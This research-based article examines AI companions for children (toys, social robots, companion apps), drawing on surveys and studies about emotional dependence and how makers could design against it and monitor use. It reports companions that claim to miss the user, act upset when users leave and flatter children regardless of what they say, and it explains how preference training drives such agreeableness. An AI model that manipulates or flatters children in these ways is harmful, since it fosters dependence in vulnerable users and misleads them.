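# AI companions for children at home: avoiding dependence and evaluating them over time

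## What children's AI companions are and what is asked of their makers

An AI companion is a conversational AI product built or used for an ongoing social relationship. It may be an app, a plush toy or a small robot. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT becomes one when a child keeps coming back to it for company. Children now talk to all of these at home, some before they can read.

*ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-year-old, called Sarah in the paper, whose family hosted a storytelling robot for eight days. The robot had finished a story about a pink axolotl and asked whether she liked it. "Yes yes, hold on, don't go to sleep," she said, and ran off to fetch her own stuffed axolotl. The robot went on to its next question. Sarah called from far away for it to hold on, but when she came back and held up the toy, it was explaining the word "gumption".

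Little went wrong in that exchange, but a child who talks like this to a machine every day for a year is in a new situation, which raises the question of what the company that sold the machine owes her. Two duties are at issue. The first is to design the companion so that it does not create or deepen emotional dependence, which means reliance on it for comfort or company that the child finds hard to give up and that interferes with sleep, relationships, skills or other activities. Attachment, an emotional bond with a person or an object, is a broader idea and often healthy, as when a child loves a stuffed rabbit. The second duty is to keep checking, in ordinary homes and after the sale, how the product affects the child.

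UNICEF already asks for something close to the design duty. *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) gives its recommendation that chatbots "should never be intentionally designed to create emotional dependency". Because of the word "intentionally", a maker could follow this recommendation and still sell a toy that some children cannot stop using, without ever finding out because it never checked. The design duty therefore covers little more than the maker's intentions unless the maker also has a duty to check.

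*Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten US parents, who opposed AI in their children's play unless they could understand how it works and its long-term effects. The paper calls for other researchers to run longitudinal studies, which measure the same children repeatedly over weeks, months or years. Asking the company that sells the toy to run such studies goes further than the paper does.

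### Toys, robots, apps and general chatbots

An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended conversation through a language model, usually over the internet. Talking toys are much older. Mattel's Hello Barbie had speech recognition years ago, but according to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), such toys ran on narrow, task-specific AI, while newer ones from companies such as Curio and Bondu run on large language models like those in adult chatbots. A language model writes a new reply each time instead of picking one from a fixed set, as a conventional digital toy does, so nobody at the company has read the reply before the child hears it. AI toys also vary in form. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* mentions teddy bears that companies sell as AI friends and a device that adds speech to any stuffed animal a child already owns.

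A social robot is an AI companion with a body that moves. ELLA, for example, has five motors, an animated face and a plush exterior. Social robots differ little from toys, and shops don't distinguish between them.

Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, have no physical body and are built around a relationship with the user. Firmino examined more than 100 AI companions, 11 of them in depth. Users can choose a companion's face and temperament, and the app may start conversations, send voice notes and "selfies", recall personal details and sell virtual gifts. General chatbots do less of this, though Firmino and Vosloo note that they increasingly give personal and relationship advice too.

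An adult normally buys the toy, but a child can open an app alone. Several of the apps Firmino tried let new users in without an age check.

### One sentence on its way through a toy

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund and reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that the toys listened in different ways. One had a button that the child holds down while speaking. Another waited for a wake word and kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker stopped. A third listened all the time and surprised the testers by joining a nearby conversation.

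Software then has to decide when the child has finished speaking, which is hard when a four-year-old pauses mid-thought. ELLA's program waits up to ten seconds for speech to begin. It ends the turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after an extra half-second if a detector judges the sentence complete. An early version took about ten seconds to reply, and children talked over it or wandered off.

Speech recognition turns the sound into text, which is all the language model receives. If a child says that a hamster died and the software writes "dyed", the model receives a sentence about a dyed hamster. Such errors can hurt a child's feelings a little. One boy in the ELLA trial asked for another story, but the software transcribed his request wrongly and the robot said goodbye. He told the researchers that he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me".

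The text goes to the language model along with some record of the conversation so far. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a research system, ToyTalk, that sends the 12 most recent messages, six from each side, plus a language model's running summary of everything earlier. Six exchanges after the child mentions the hamster, her own words are no longer sent, and the model receives only what the summary includes about it. Commercial toys may also have conversational memory, which reuses what a child said in earlier sessions and lets a toy ask about the hamster the next week.

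A guardrail, which is a rule or filter meant to stop harmful replies, may check the reply before it reaches the child. In ELLA, a separate model screens each reply written during the conversation and, if it detects something unsafe, has the language model write another. The researchers also read every story and prepared question before the trial. A maker cannot review everything in advance if its toy talks about any topic. Finally, a synthetic voice reads the reply aloud, and ELLA starts playing the first piece of audio before the rest is ready.

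### Who controls which step

The toy maker makes most of the choices, including how the microphone works, which model to use, what character and voice the toy has, and what it stores. It also adds the child-specific guardrails. Murray and colleagues found that toys for ages 3 to 12 run largely on the same technology as adult chatbots, with the toy companies' own restrictions on top. Few makers build every part. Even ELLA, a university project, used language and speech models from OpenAI and a safety filter from Meta.

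The model provider decides who may use its model and can withdraw access even after a toy is on sale. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the Singapore maker of a teddy bear called Kumma, after PIRG published what the bear had said to its testers. It is less clear how firmly providers use this power. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that FoloToy went on advertising an OpenAI model while OpenAI maintained that the ban stood. FoloToy may have been using a model whose weights anyone can download, in which case no provider could cut off its access.

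Toy makers can also get access to AI models easily. When PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked whether the planned product was for minors. PIRG then built an imitation teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18, but those limits do not seem to apply to a toy maker that pays to use the same model. OpenAI says the toy maker must keep minors safe, though OpenAI also runs automated checks for harmful use. Google forbids developers to put its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Gemini.

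App stores control which companion apps they list, and Firmino and Vosloo want them to enforce their own child-safety policies. The stores have much less control over toys, because at most they can act on the phone app that goes with a toy.

### How many children use them

*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) gives the best breakdown by age for US children old enough to answer a survey. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for the report in March 2026.

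| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used any kind of AI | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Use AI every day | 17% | 28% | 30% |
| Have used an AI chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (AI users only) | 29% | 39% | 48% |
| Use AI on a device of their own (AI users only) | 64% | 83% | 94% |

The first row is weak evidence about companionship because "any kind of AI" includes the summaries at the top of a Google search. The row on feelings is more relevant. Even so, only 5% of all the children would take a personal problem to a chatbot first. Most would go to an adult they trust.

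*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports that YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents of children that age between 24 and 30 June 2026, for the policy organisation interface. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. Both figures are group averages, so they cannot show how many parents misjudge their own child, and children may exaggerate. But if the children are right, relying on parents' reports would miss about a third of the weekly users in that age group.

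In the same age group, 23% used the AI inside social media apps and 16% regularly used AI companions, although most companion services bar children under 13. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it. Across the whole sample, 59% of companion users felt they spent more time on companions than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general chatbots. Galissaire rightly warns against reading this as addiction, since wishing you had stopped earlier is not enough to establish it. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers, but unhappy teenagers may simply be more likely to seek out a companion.

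French figures probably underestimate use in other countries. Digital Wellness Lab (2026) compared teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States and found AI least present in French teenagers' lives. An earlier American survey, covered in Digital Journal's *Three quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks*, found that nearly three in four teenagers had tried a companion and more than half were regular users. Some widely quoted figures include adults as well as children. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in four countries had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

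For children under nine, the evidence comes from their parents. *AI in the Toy Box* (Robb and Mann, 2026) reports a December 2025 Common Sense Media poll of 1,004 US parents of children up to age 8. The headline figure of 49% combines parents who have bought an AI toy with those only considering one. Another 43% neither owned one nor planned to. Ownership alone is much lower, at 19% among parents of children aged 5 to 8 and 12% among parents of younger children.

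Most of these parents (56%) did not want the toy to be a companion to their child, while 19% did. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 22% instead of 19%, but the poll report is the better source for its own result. Among parents whose child already used an AI toy daily, 48% had at least some interest in companionship, compared with 12% of those whose child used none. Parents who like the idea may buy the toys, or parents may get used to the idea after their child has one. One poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

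The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reports a far higher figure for Britain, from a British Standards Institution poll in which 50% of children aged 16 and under had an AI-powered toy or learning device. That category included smart tablets, whereas Robb and Mann left out even Alexa and Siri, so the two polls hardly measure the same thing.

### What is different about a home

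Most research on robots that teach language took place in laboratories or classrooms, as Antony and colleagues observe. In those settings an adult is there to watch what happens, whereas a parent at home may be busy with other tasks, such as making dinner. In the Common Sense Media poll, a third of parents whose children use AI toys were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. In the British poll, 54% of parents would let a child play with an AI toy unsupervised, according to Newswav's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device*. Nominet's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Report* (2026) found that only 19% of UK parents had set any rules for AI use at home.

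A companion's record of a child can include other people's contributions. When ELLA asked a six-year-old, Susan, what had happened in the story, her older sibling whispered the answer, Susan repeated it, and the robot congratulated her. ELLA could not tell speakers apart, so anyone who read only the transcript would think Susan had remembered the answer herself. Shared devices can also combine several people's use in one history, and 37% of the 9- to 12-year-old AI users in the American census used a family device.

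ELLA misheard children in noisy rooms, so some families hushed siblings or moved the robot from the living room to a bedroom. These changes may well have improved the speech recognition, but moving the robot also made it harder for parents to overhear the conversation. A toy kept in a bedroom is also there at bedtime, when a tired child may most want company and a study run at school can't observe how the child uses it.

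Repetition can also wear down a child's interest. Children in the ELLA trial spent an average of 1.4 hours in total with the robot over eight days, and some parents noticed excitement fading once the words and the story pattern grew familiar. Researchers call the extra interest at the start the novelty effect. Some commercial toys include 30 hours of use a month before the family has to pay, according to Common Sense Media's assessment. That is about an hour a day, so a child who used the full allowance would pass the ELLA average on the second day.

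## When attachment to a companion becomes dependence

A nine-year-old who chats to her talking bear every afternoon while she draws, but drops it when a friend rings the doorbell, is a frequent user. If she wants it beside her at dinner and cries after leaving it at her grandmother's, she is attached to it. If she asks it how to spell words and which jumper to wear, she relies on it for practical help, which may be bad for her spelling but isn't emotional dependence. She is emotionally dependent if she will talk only to the bear after every quarrel at school, keeps talking past midnight, turns down invitations to get back to it, and has tried to stop and failed.

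Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, make a similar distinction. In their terms, turning to an AI for comfort is reliance, which can be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, exclusive or "autonomy-reducing", as when users let the AI decide whether their own feelings are justified. The researchers studied 114 transcripts that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour they list as a sign of overreliance in 63.2% of the transcripts. Visible harm, which is a separate question, appeared in 10.5%.

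Much of that gap comes from what the list counts. More than three-fifths of the instances were users sharing their private lives or treating the AI as a real companion, and children do both with stuffed animals. A duty to prevent everything on the list would rule out most of the toys children love. Emotional dependence is narrower, because the companion must also be hard to give up and leave the child worse off in some way.

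Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker (2026), in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, also distinguish attachment from dependence. Their framework, DOSAD, has five headings: data harvesting, overtrust, sexual interactions, attachment and manipulation, and dependence through compulsive use. The attachment heading covers chatbots that tell a teenager "I understand you", and companies that then charge for access to the chatbot. The dependence heading covers constant availability and support, combined with features such as notifications. The distinction is sound but hard to apply. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, merged the two headings when they used the framework to sort Reddit posts.

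### The blanket and the talking bear

Children formed strong bonds with objects long before AI companions existed. In *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena*, the British paediatrician and psychoanalyst Winnicott (1958) used the term "transitional object" for an infant's first treasured possession, often the corner of a blanket or something soft. He observed that most mothers expect infants to become "as it were, addicted" to such objects. One boy adopted the stitched end of a blanket at five or six months, called it "Baa", and later accepted a soft green jersey instead. With his Baa, he stopped being anxious and, near bedtime, fell asleep within minutes.

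Winnicott's theory rests on case histories, and he said he did not mean exactly the little child's teddy bear. But he did describe how a healthy attachment to an object develops. In his account, the infant has rights over the object, which must survive love, hatred and plain aggression. It must never change unless the infant changes it, so a sensible mother leaves it dirty and smelly. Over the years it loses its meaning, and the child neither forgets it nor mourns it.

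Children have told teddy bears their secrets for generations, and developmental researchers regard these bonds as ordinary and healthy. AI toys differ because they talk back, so in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) favors regulating what they say and how they respond over banning them. On this view, attachment is a bigger worry with a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend app that a child downloads in private.

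Hinduja is right about the bond itself. A child's love for an AI toy is no more worrying in itself than a child's love for a rabbit. The comparison holds even though the toy talks back, since Winnicott thought the object had to seem to have some life of its own. But an infant imagines the life in a blanket, while a company supplies much of the life in an AI toy and can change it overnight. Winnicott did not expect to see mourning for the object, but a chatbot user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) did mourn after an update, saying "the character was dead".

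They argue that a companion feels mutual because it answers the user's own words, draws on a remembered past and seems to be somebody. It can also make demands. One user described a character that acted upset when told about an absence. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". A child can outgrow a blanket without letting anyone down, but a toy that asks her to stay is harder to outgrow, and knowing that it is a machine may not help much.

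The best evidence on how quickly such bonds develop comes from adults. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.AI, then had 110 of the users chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that had little personality but could draw on earlier sessions. From the third week, participants' perceptions of this chatbot began to converge on those of their own companions. All of them already had a companion, which probably influenced their view of the new one, and 84 completed the fourth week. Still, a bond can apparently form over a few weekly chats without a plush body or a carefully written character.

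### Ages 4, 10 and 17

The same behaviour can mean different things at different ages. It is typical for a four-year-old to think her toy is alive, and if she needs it at bedtime, she is using it as the kind of comfort object Winnicott described. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* treats young children's bonds with AI as an extension of parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with media figures or characters. Parents usually control when the toy is on, which limits compulsive use. It would be more worrying if a child stopped accepting comfort from her parents or lost interest in other play. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reviewed dozens of studies and concluded that chatbots could help young children's language but could also distort how they see social interaction.

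By ten, children hold a mixture of beliefs. Radesky and colleagues cite a study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 65% believed that an AI assistant could be a friend and 48% that it would be good company when lonely. A child can hold these opinions about a voice assistant without ever turning to one for comfort. Children also half-believed such things about toys long before AI companions. Winnicott met a boy of eleven, with a normal grasp of reality, who said of a purple toy rabbit he had given away, "It still visits me." But access changes around this age. Many ten-year-olds have their own device and can go back to a companion without asking, so it starts to matter whether they can stop when they want to.

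A seventeen-year-old knows that the companion is software. Confiding in someone outside the family is normal at that age, so secrecy is weak evidence of dependence. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* identifies long-term, exclusive reliance as the risk, because teenagers learn to handle conflict by having conflicts and resolving them. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026) notes that relationships with AI often involve no negotiation or sacrifice, though they may make a teenager feel less lonely. The clearest signs of dependence at this age are lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and abandoned friends. Unlike a four-year-old, a teenager can also say that they want to stop but can't.

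### How researchers measure dependence

Most studies use questionnaires written for adults. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) translates one such questionnaire, the LLM-D12, which separates practical reliance ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions") from relationship dependency. One relationship item is that the AI "adds to my social life", so a teenager whose companion helped her make friends would score as more dependent.

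Other questionnaires measure more directly how hard it would be to give a companion up. Hwang and colleagues asked whether people felt an urge to use their companion more and more, and whether they would become restless without it. But people may not recognise themselves in such statements. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the items on a dependence scale. When asked whether they always needed chatbots to be available, they scored 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 for the others. The item separates the two groups, but a cut-off at "agree" would miss many people who consider themselves dependent.

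Young children can't fill in these forms, and older ones would struggle with some of the wording. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes an item stating that not being able to continue with the AI would *not* cause distress, a double negative that would confuse many ten-year-olds.

Parents can answer questions for a young child. They are in a good position to notice lost sleep or a change in play, but are less likely to know what the child tells a toy in the bedroom.

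Usage logs don't rely on people remembering what they did. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could find 14 behaviours in transcripts, and at least one set-up met their standard for 12 of them. No set-up met it for compulsive return or for saying that one no longer needs to talk to others, which are among the listed behaviours closest to dependence. The models had few examples to find, since those two behaviours appeared once and five times. Among the 63 people whose logs had usable timestamps, the median history also covered only about a tenth of a day, which is hardly long enough to show compulsive return.

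Logs of young children are also hard to interpret because much of what a four-year-old says to a toy is pretend. The researchers excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, since words spoken in character may not show what the user feels. Applying the same rule to a four-year-old would remove a good part of her log. The log can also attribute a sibling's answer to her, as happened with Susan and ELLA, and it doesn't show that she skipped a visit to a friend.

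The remaining method is to see what happens when the companion goes away. Nguyen and colleagues recount that some users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems when it shut down. One post in the study by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi described a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. These reactions are serious, though the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* concludes that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder. A single outburst from a young child is weak evidence of dependence, because she may howl just as loudly when a parent switches off a cartoon or washes her favorite blanket. The next few days are more informative, because they show whether she sleeps, plays and lets somebody else comfort her.

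### What teenagers and parents write on Reddit

Some of the most vivid evidence of dependence comes from Reddit. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, searched the Character.AI forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "rely". A language model picked out posts by writers who appeared to be 13 to 17, and a manual check left 318 posts from 291 accounts. The researchers compared them with a standard model of behavioural addiction. It has six parts:

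- the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience)
- it changes their mood
- they need more of it (tolerance)
- they feel bad without it (withdrawal)
- it conflicts with the rest of their life
- they relapse after quitting

Many of the teenagers had started using companions for support or creative play. They went on to post about strong attachment, failed attempts to quit, lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships. Some stopped when they recognised the harm or when life offline improved, and others when the platform imposed restrictions.

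Namvarpour, Chang and Razi searched more widely, starting with 895,600 posts from 260 forums. A language model classified 3,930 posts as relevant to teenagers, and the researchers grouped 17,053 quotations from them by topic. One writer used a companion almost daily "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". The researchers judged dependence by what the writer gave up, not by how often they used the companion. Another writer practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

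Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' forums with 139 from parents' forums, dated between January 2023 and July 2026. They used a language model to label the posts after checking it against human coders.

| Subject of the post | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
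| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can see. Hours of late-night chatting leave traces, and explicit messages stand out in a chat log, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other. The explanation is plausible, but the parents were writing about other children, many of them much younger than these teenagers, so the table can't show what any particular parent missed.

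We also can't tell from these posts how common dependence is. The 19% is a share of posts about AI companions, so it doesn't mean that 19% of teenage users are dependent. People often post because something has gone wrong, and parents in particular go to these forums for help. The Character.AI study searched for words related to addiction, so it was unlikely to include contented users. Reddit's users are not typical teenagers, and the researchers had to infer ages from the text. Still, some young people describe this kind of dependence in detail, which is reason enough to look for it in better samples.

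### Two objections

Some critics reject the vocabulary of addiction. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that "addiction" is not a scientifically or medically accurate term for chatbot use. It says that alcohol and tobacco harm children whatever the brand, whereas chatbots differ from one another, and a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. It adds that parasocial bonds, such as children's love for Elmo, are common and not inherently harmful.

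ITIF has a good case against the word "addiction". Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues avoid calling the teenagers addicts, and *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns against treating intensive use as a disorder in itself. But if a companion regularly keeps a ten-year-old up until one in the morning, its maker has a duty to fix that, with or without a diagnosis. ITIF concedes part of this when it lists, among the negative uses of rewards, a companion that turns "sad" or "emotionally distant" if a user fails to log in. It would leave the remedy mainly to parental controls, but these work only if parents know what to control.

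Some children may be better off relying on a companion. ITIF points out that companions are available at any hour, including when a lonely child has nobody to talk to or the adults around her can't cope. Berkane and colleagues quote one teenager who had no family to confide in and another who said a bot had told them that life was worth living. Parents described benefits mainly for young or neurodivergent children. One said that a five-year-old spoke more fluently with an AI than with other children, and another said that an autistic child could keep up a conversation with one. A disabled child who can't easily get out to see friends might also benefit.

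These are anecdotes, and practice in social skills came up in only five of the 139 parents' posts. The children who might benefit also overlap with those at risk. Radesky and colleagues expect lonely teenagers, and young people with neurodivergence or weak social skills, to be especially drawn to companions. *I am here for you* (2025) finds that companions with a relational style, which talk like a caring friend, appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. So heavy use by a lonely child could mean that the companion is helping her, or that it is making it easier for her to avoid people. Telling which means comparing her with how she would be without it. An autistic boy who talks to a robot for an hour a day relies on it, but he may well be better off if he also talks more to his sister. The same hour would be more worrying if he stopped talking to her.

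### Which reliance a duty could target

A reasonable duty would not cover frequent use or attachment. It would leave practical reliance to parents and teachers unless the child can no longer manage without the product. The two remaining targets require different evidence.

A companion that acts hurt when a child leaves, or discourages her from seeing other people, pushes her towards dependence, whether or not she has become dependent yet. People can object to the product's conduct without measuring the child's dependence, and even the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objects to some of it.

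A child is emotionally dependent on a companion when they find it hard to stop using it and are harmed by using it. The maker can't know in advance which children will be affected, so its duty would be to look for this pattern over weeks and respond when it appears. A legal phrase such as "likely to create emotional dependencies" is workable only if it means something this specific. One user in the study by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi had relied on an app to manage their mental health, then lost access because they were a minor. For a child in that position, the maker should reduce the reliance gradually and help the child find other support before access ends.

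## Design features that build dependence and what can replace them

A companion's replies can build dependence even when each one looks harmless. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. A kind aunt might say the same things, but a machine that says them every night and is never busy could teach a child to take each new upset to it first.

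The transcripts that adults donated to Nguyen and colleagues show this kind of loop. Users told a chatbot about a problem, got support and returned with the next one, and some came to depend on it for advice. One user, who had nobody else to talk to, felt sad about "venting to an AI". A maker can change several parts of this loop, including how the companion talks and what happens when the child tries to leave.

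### Claims of feeling and friendship

A companion claims feelings when it tells a child that it missed her or is proud of her, and some companions also invent a past to match. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a workshop where people from AI companies, children's charities and universities wrote pairs of replies to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both replies gave nearly the same advice: talk when you are both calm, and say that you want other friends too. The warmer reply added that the AI "went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and asked to hear what the friend said next, so that the teenager and the AI could plan what to send. The cooler reply suggested talking to a trusted adult. Participants consistently judged the warmer reply riskier, though they found its advice sound.

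Those were experts judging replies that they had written themselves. For *I am here for you*, psychologists asked young people. They showed two conversations to 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and to one parent of each. In both conversations a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project, and decides by the end to say something tomorrow. The relational AI says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime" and later that it is proud of the student. The transparent AI says that AI doesn't experience feelings, that many students feel left out in such situations, and that explaining calmly usually helps. Everyone read both conversations, in random order. The adolescents gave these average ratings:

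| Rating out of 5 | Relational AI | Transparent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Excluding the 31 who wanted neither or weren't sure, 67% of the adolescents preferred the relational AI, 14% preferred the transparent one, and 19% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their own child leaned the same way but less strongly. Among them, 53% preferred the relational style, which had worried the experts, 29% preferred the transparent one, and 18% liked both equally.

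Parents of the adolescents who preferred the relational AI reported worse family relationships than parents of those who preferred the transparent one. The adolescents who preferred the relational AI also reported more stress and anxiety. The gaps were moderate. Family relationship scores averaged 46.6 in the relational group and 51.9 in the transparent group, on a scale where 50 is typical and about two-thirds of children score between 40 and 60. Depressive symptoms did not differ clearly between the groups. Boys rated the relational AI higher than girls did on all five measures.

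The researchers conclude that a transparent style can keep a chatbot helpful, because the difference in the last row of the table was not statistically significant. But that difference, 0.41 points, is larger than the difference in trust, which was significant, so young people may well feel a little less helped by an AI that keeps mentioning what it lacks. The experiment also can't show which part of the relational style mattered, since sympathy, first-person talk and promises appeared together. The student's own lines differed too, with "Today was awful" in one version and "Today wasn't good" in the other. Nobody in the study chatted with either AI, so it measured a preference between two pages of text and did not measure dependence.

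Longer-term evidence comes from adults. In the four-week experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people grew more attached to an AI that sought a relationship with them, even as its appeal wore off. They were also more likely to want to discuss their problems with it between sessions. Attachment peaked when the AI was only moderately relationship-seeking, so a maker who tones down an effusive toy bear to a merely warm one might strengthen the bond. The researchers add that growing attachment alongside fading excitement needn't be a bad sign, because healthy friendships between people develop the same way.

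A toy needs some personality, but makers can stop it from claiming to need the child. In the sessions that researchers ran for *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, a plush rocket called Grok told children that its birthday was 28 August, and they asked when its friends' birthdays were. That is ordinary pretend play, whereas a rocket that says it will be lonely tonight makes the child responsible for comforting it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi similarly advise that an AI should not imply it has needs that the user must satisfy. Participants in Neugnot-Cerioli's workshop agreed that an AI should not leave under-18s in doubt about whether it is human, but could not agree on how much empathy is too much, or whether a fictional character may talk about physical sensations.

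Makers can also have the companion say that it is a machine. *I am here for you* cites experiments in which young children trusted a robot less, and felt less close to it, when it said it lacked human psychology. This is evidence that reminders work within a session, but we don't know whether the same children would use the robot less months later. Teenagers who know that a character is software still feel guilty about leaving it. Reminders also have drawbacks. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of 100 studies of young people and AI, report that long explanations overwhelm children and that one child felt sad because a chatbot showed empathy but could not return the child's feelings. A short, concrete reminder during play ("I can't see your drawing, so tell me about it") seems safer than a disclaimer given to a crying child.

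### Agreement that nobody designed

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* studied eight children aged 6 to 11 as they played with three plush toys made by Curio, over two sessions in October 2025. The researchers filmed the play, collected the toys' conversation logs and asked the children to finish comics about toys that misbehave. A boy they call Elias told his toy that he was smarter than it, and the toy agreed that he was really smart. When he called it fake and asked whether it had chocolate on its face, it replied that its favorite candy was him. Other children called the toys ugly and dumb and talked of throwing them in the ocean, but the toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When one boy said he wanted to kill Grok, the toy misheard this as something about "killing rocks" and continued the conversation on that basis.

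The teasing got worse over time, and the researchers think the children had learned that it had few consequences. This is a reason to worry about manners, but it hardly seems like dependence. If anything, the toys' constant niceness made the children think less of them.

A companion's agreement probably affects a child differently when she is alone and has just quarrelled with somebody. If she says that her friend was mean, the companion agrees, whereas a sister might have asked what she did first. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that adolescents need this kind of friction because unexpected responses make them revise their assumptions. A companion that never provides it becomes the most comfortable one to turn to after the next quarrel. Saha and colleagues found that parents and experts shared this worry and were also concerned that autistic teenagers might come to expect people to be as patient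 as a machine. This account is plausible but rests more on expert judgment than on measured changes in children.

When a toy flatters, the cause is often its language model's training rather than a decision by anyone at the company. After the model learns to continue text, developers train it on people's judgments. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55 times in 100, agreeable replies will score slightly higher on every subject, and many rounds of training can make the model habitually agreeable.

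Training on raters' preferences can also encourage relational talk. If the adolescents who read the two conversations had been the raters, they would have chosen the relational AI in 83% of the comparisons in which they had a favorite, though they saw no clear difference in how much it helped. A company that trained on time spent in the app would be rewarding something even further from the child's interests.

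A toy maker that rents its model can't undo this training, but it can instruct the model to disagree at times and read samples to check whether it does. The model's developer could recruit different judges, such as child psychologists who mark a reply down when it takes a child's side too quickly. Saha and colleagues found no measure of that sort in any of the 100 studies. Different people train the models and study the children, and those who study children treat the model as fixed.

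The researchers who watched the Curio toys ask whether such toys might set boundaries, resist or "signal discomfort" when children insult them. But a toy that says "that hurts my feelings" would teach kindness by claiming to have feelings, which the transparent style avoids. The toy could set the boundary without that claim by saying, "Let's not call anybody ugly. Do you want a different game?" A maker could find out in an afternoon whether six-year-olds would take any notice.

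### Memory and yesterday's distress

If a companion asks a child about her hamster that died the day before, she may take the question as proof that it has been thinking about her. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi want users to have clear ways to delete the companion's memories or start again.

Makers can also charge for memory. One of the comics in the Curio study showed a toy that forgets a child's friends and then asks for a paid subscription to extend its memory. A girl called Sofia accepted the idea but haggled over the price, asking whether she would really need to pay $4.99 a month. In another comic, a toy reveals a child's secret in front of the family. A child called Elias drew himself throwing it in the trash, while a girl called Ivy wanted an apology and decided to tell it no more secrets. The children were reacting to invented stories, but their responses suggest that children think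 a toy that remembers can betray them.

The simplest remedy is for the companion to delete its memory of each session when it ends. This weakens the impression that the toy knows the child and leaves less data for hackers to steal. But suppose a twelve-year-old tells a companion on Tuesday night that she wants to die, and on Wednesday asks it to help her write a goodbye letter to her friends. A companion that remembers Tuesday's conversation might recognise the danger, while one that doesn't might assume she is moving to another school and help her write the letter. Roeingh raises the same problem, which is the best argument against deleting memory after every session.

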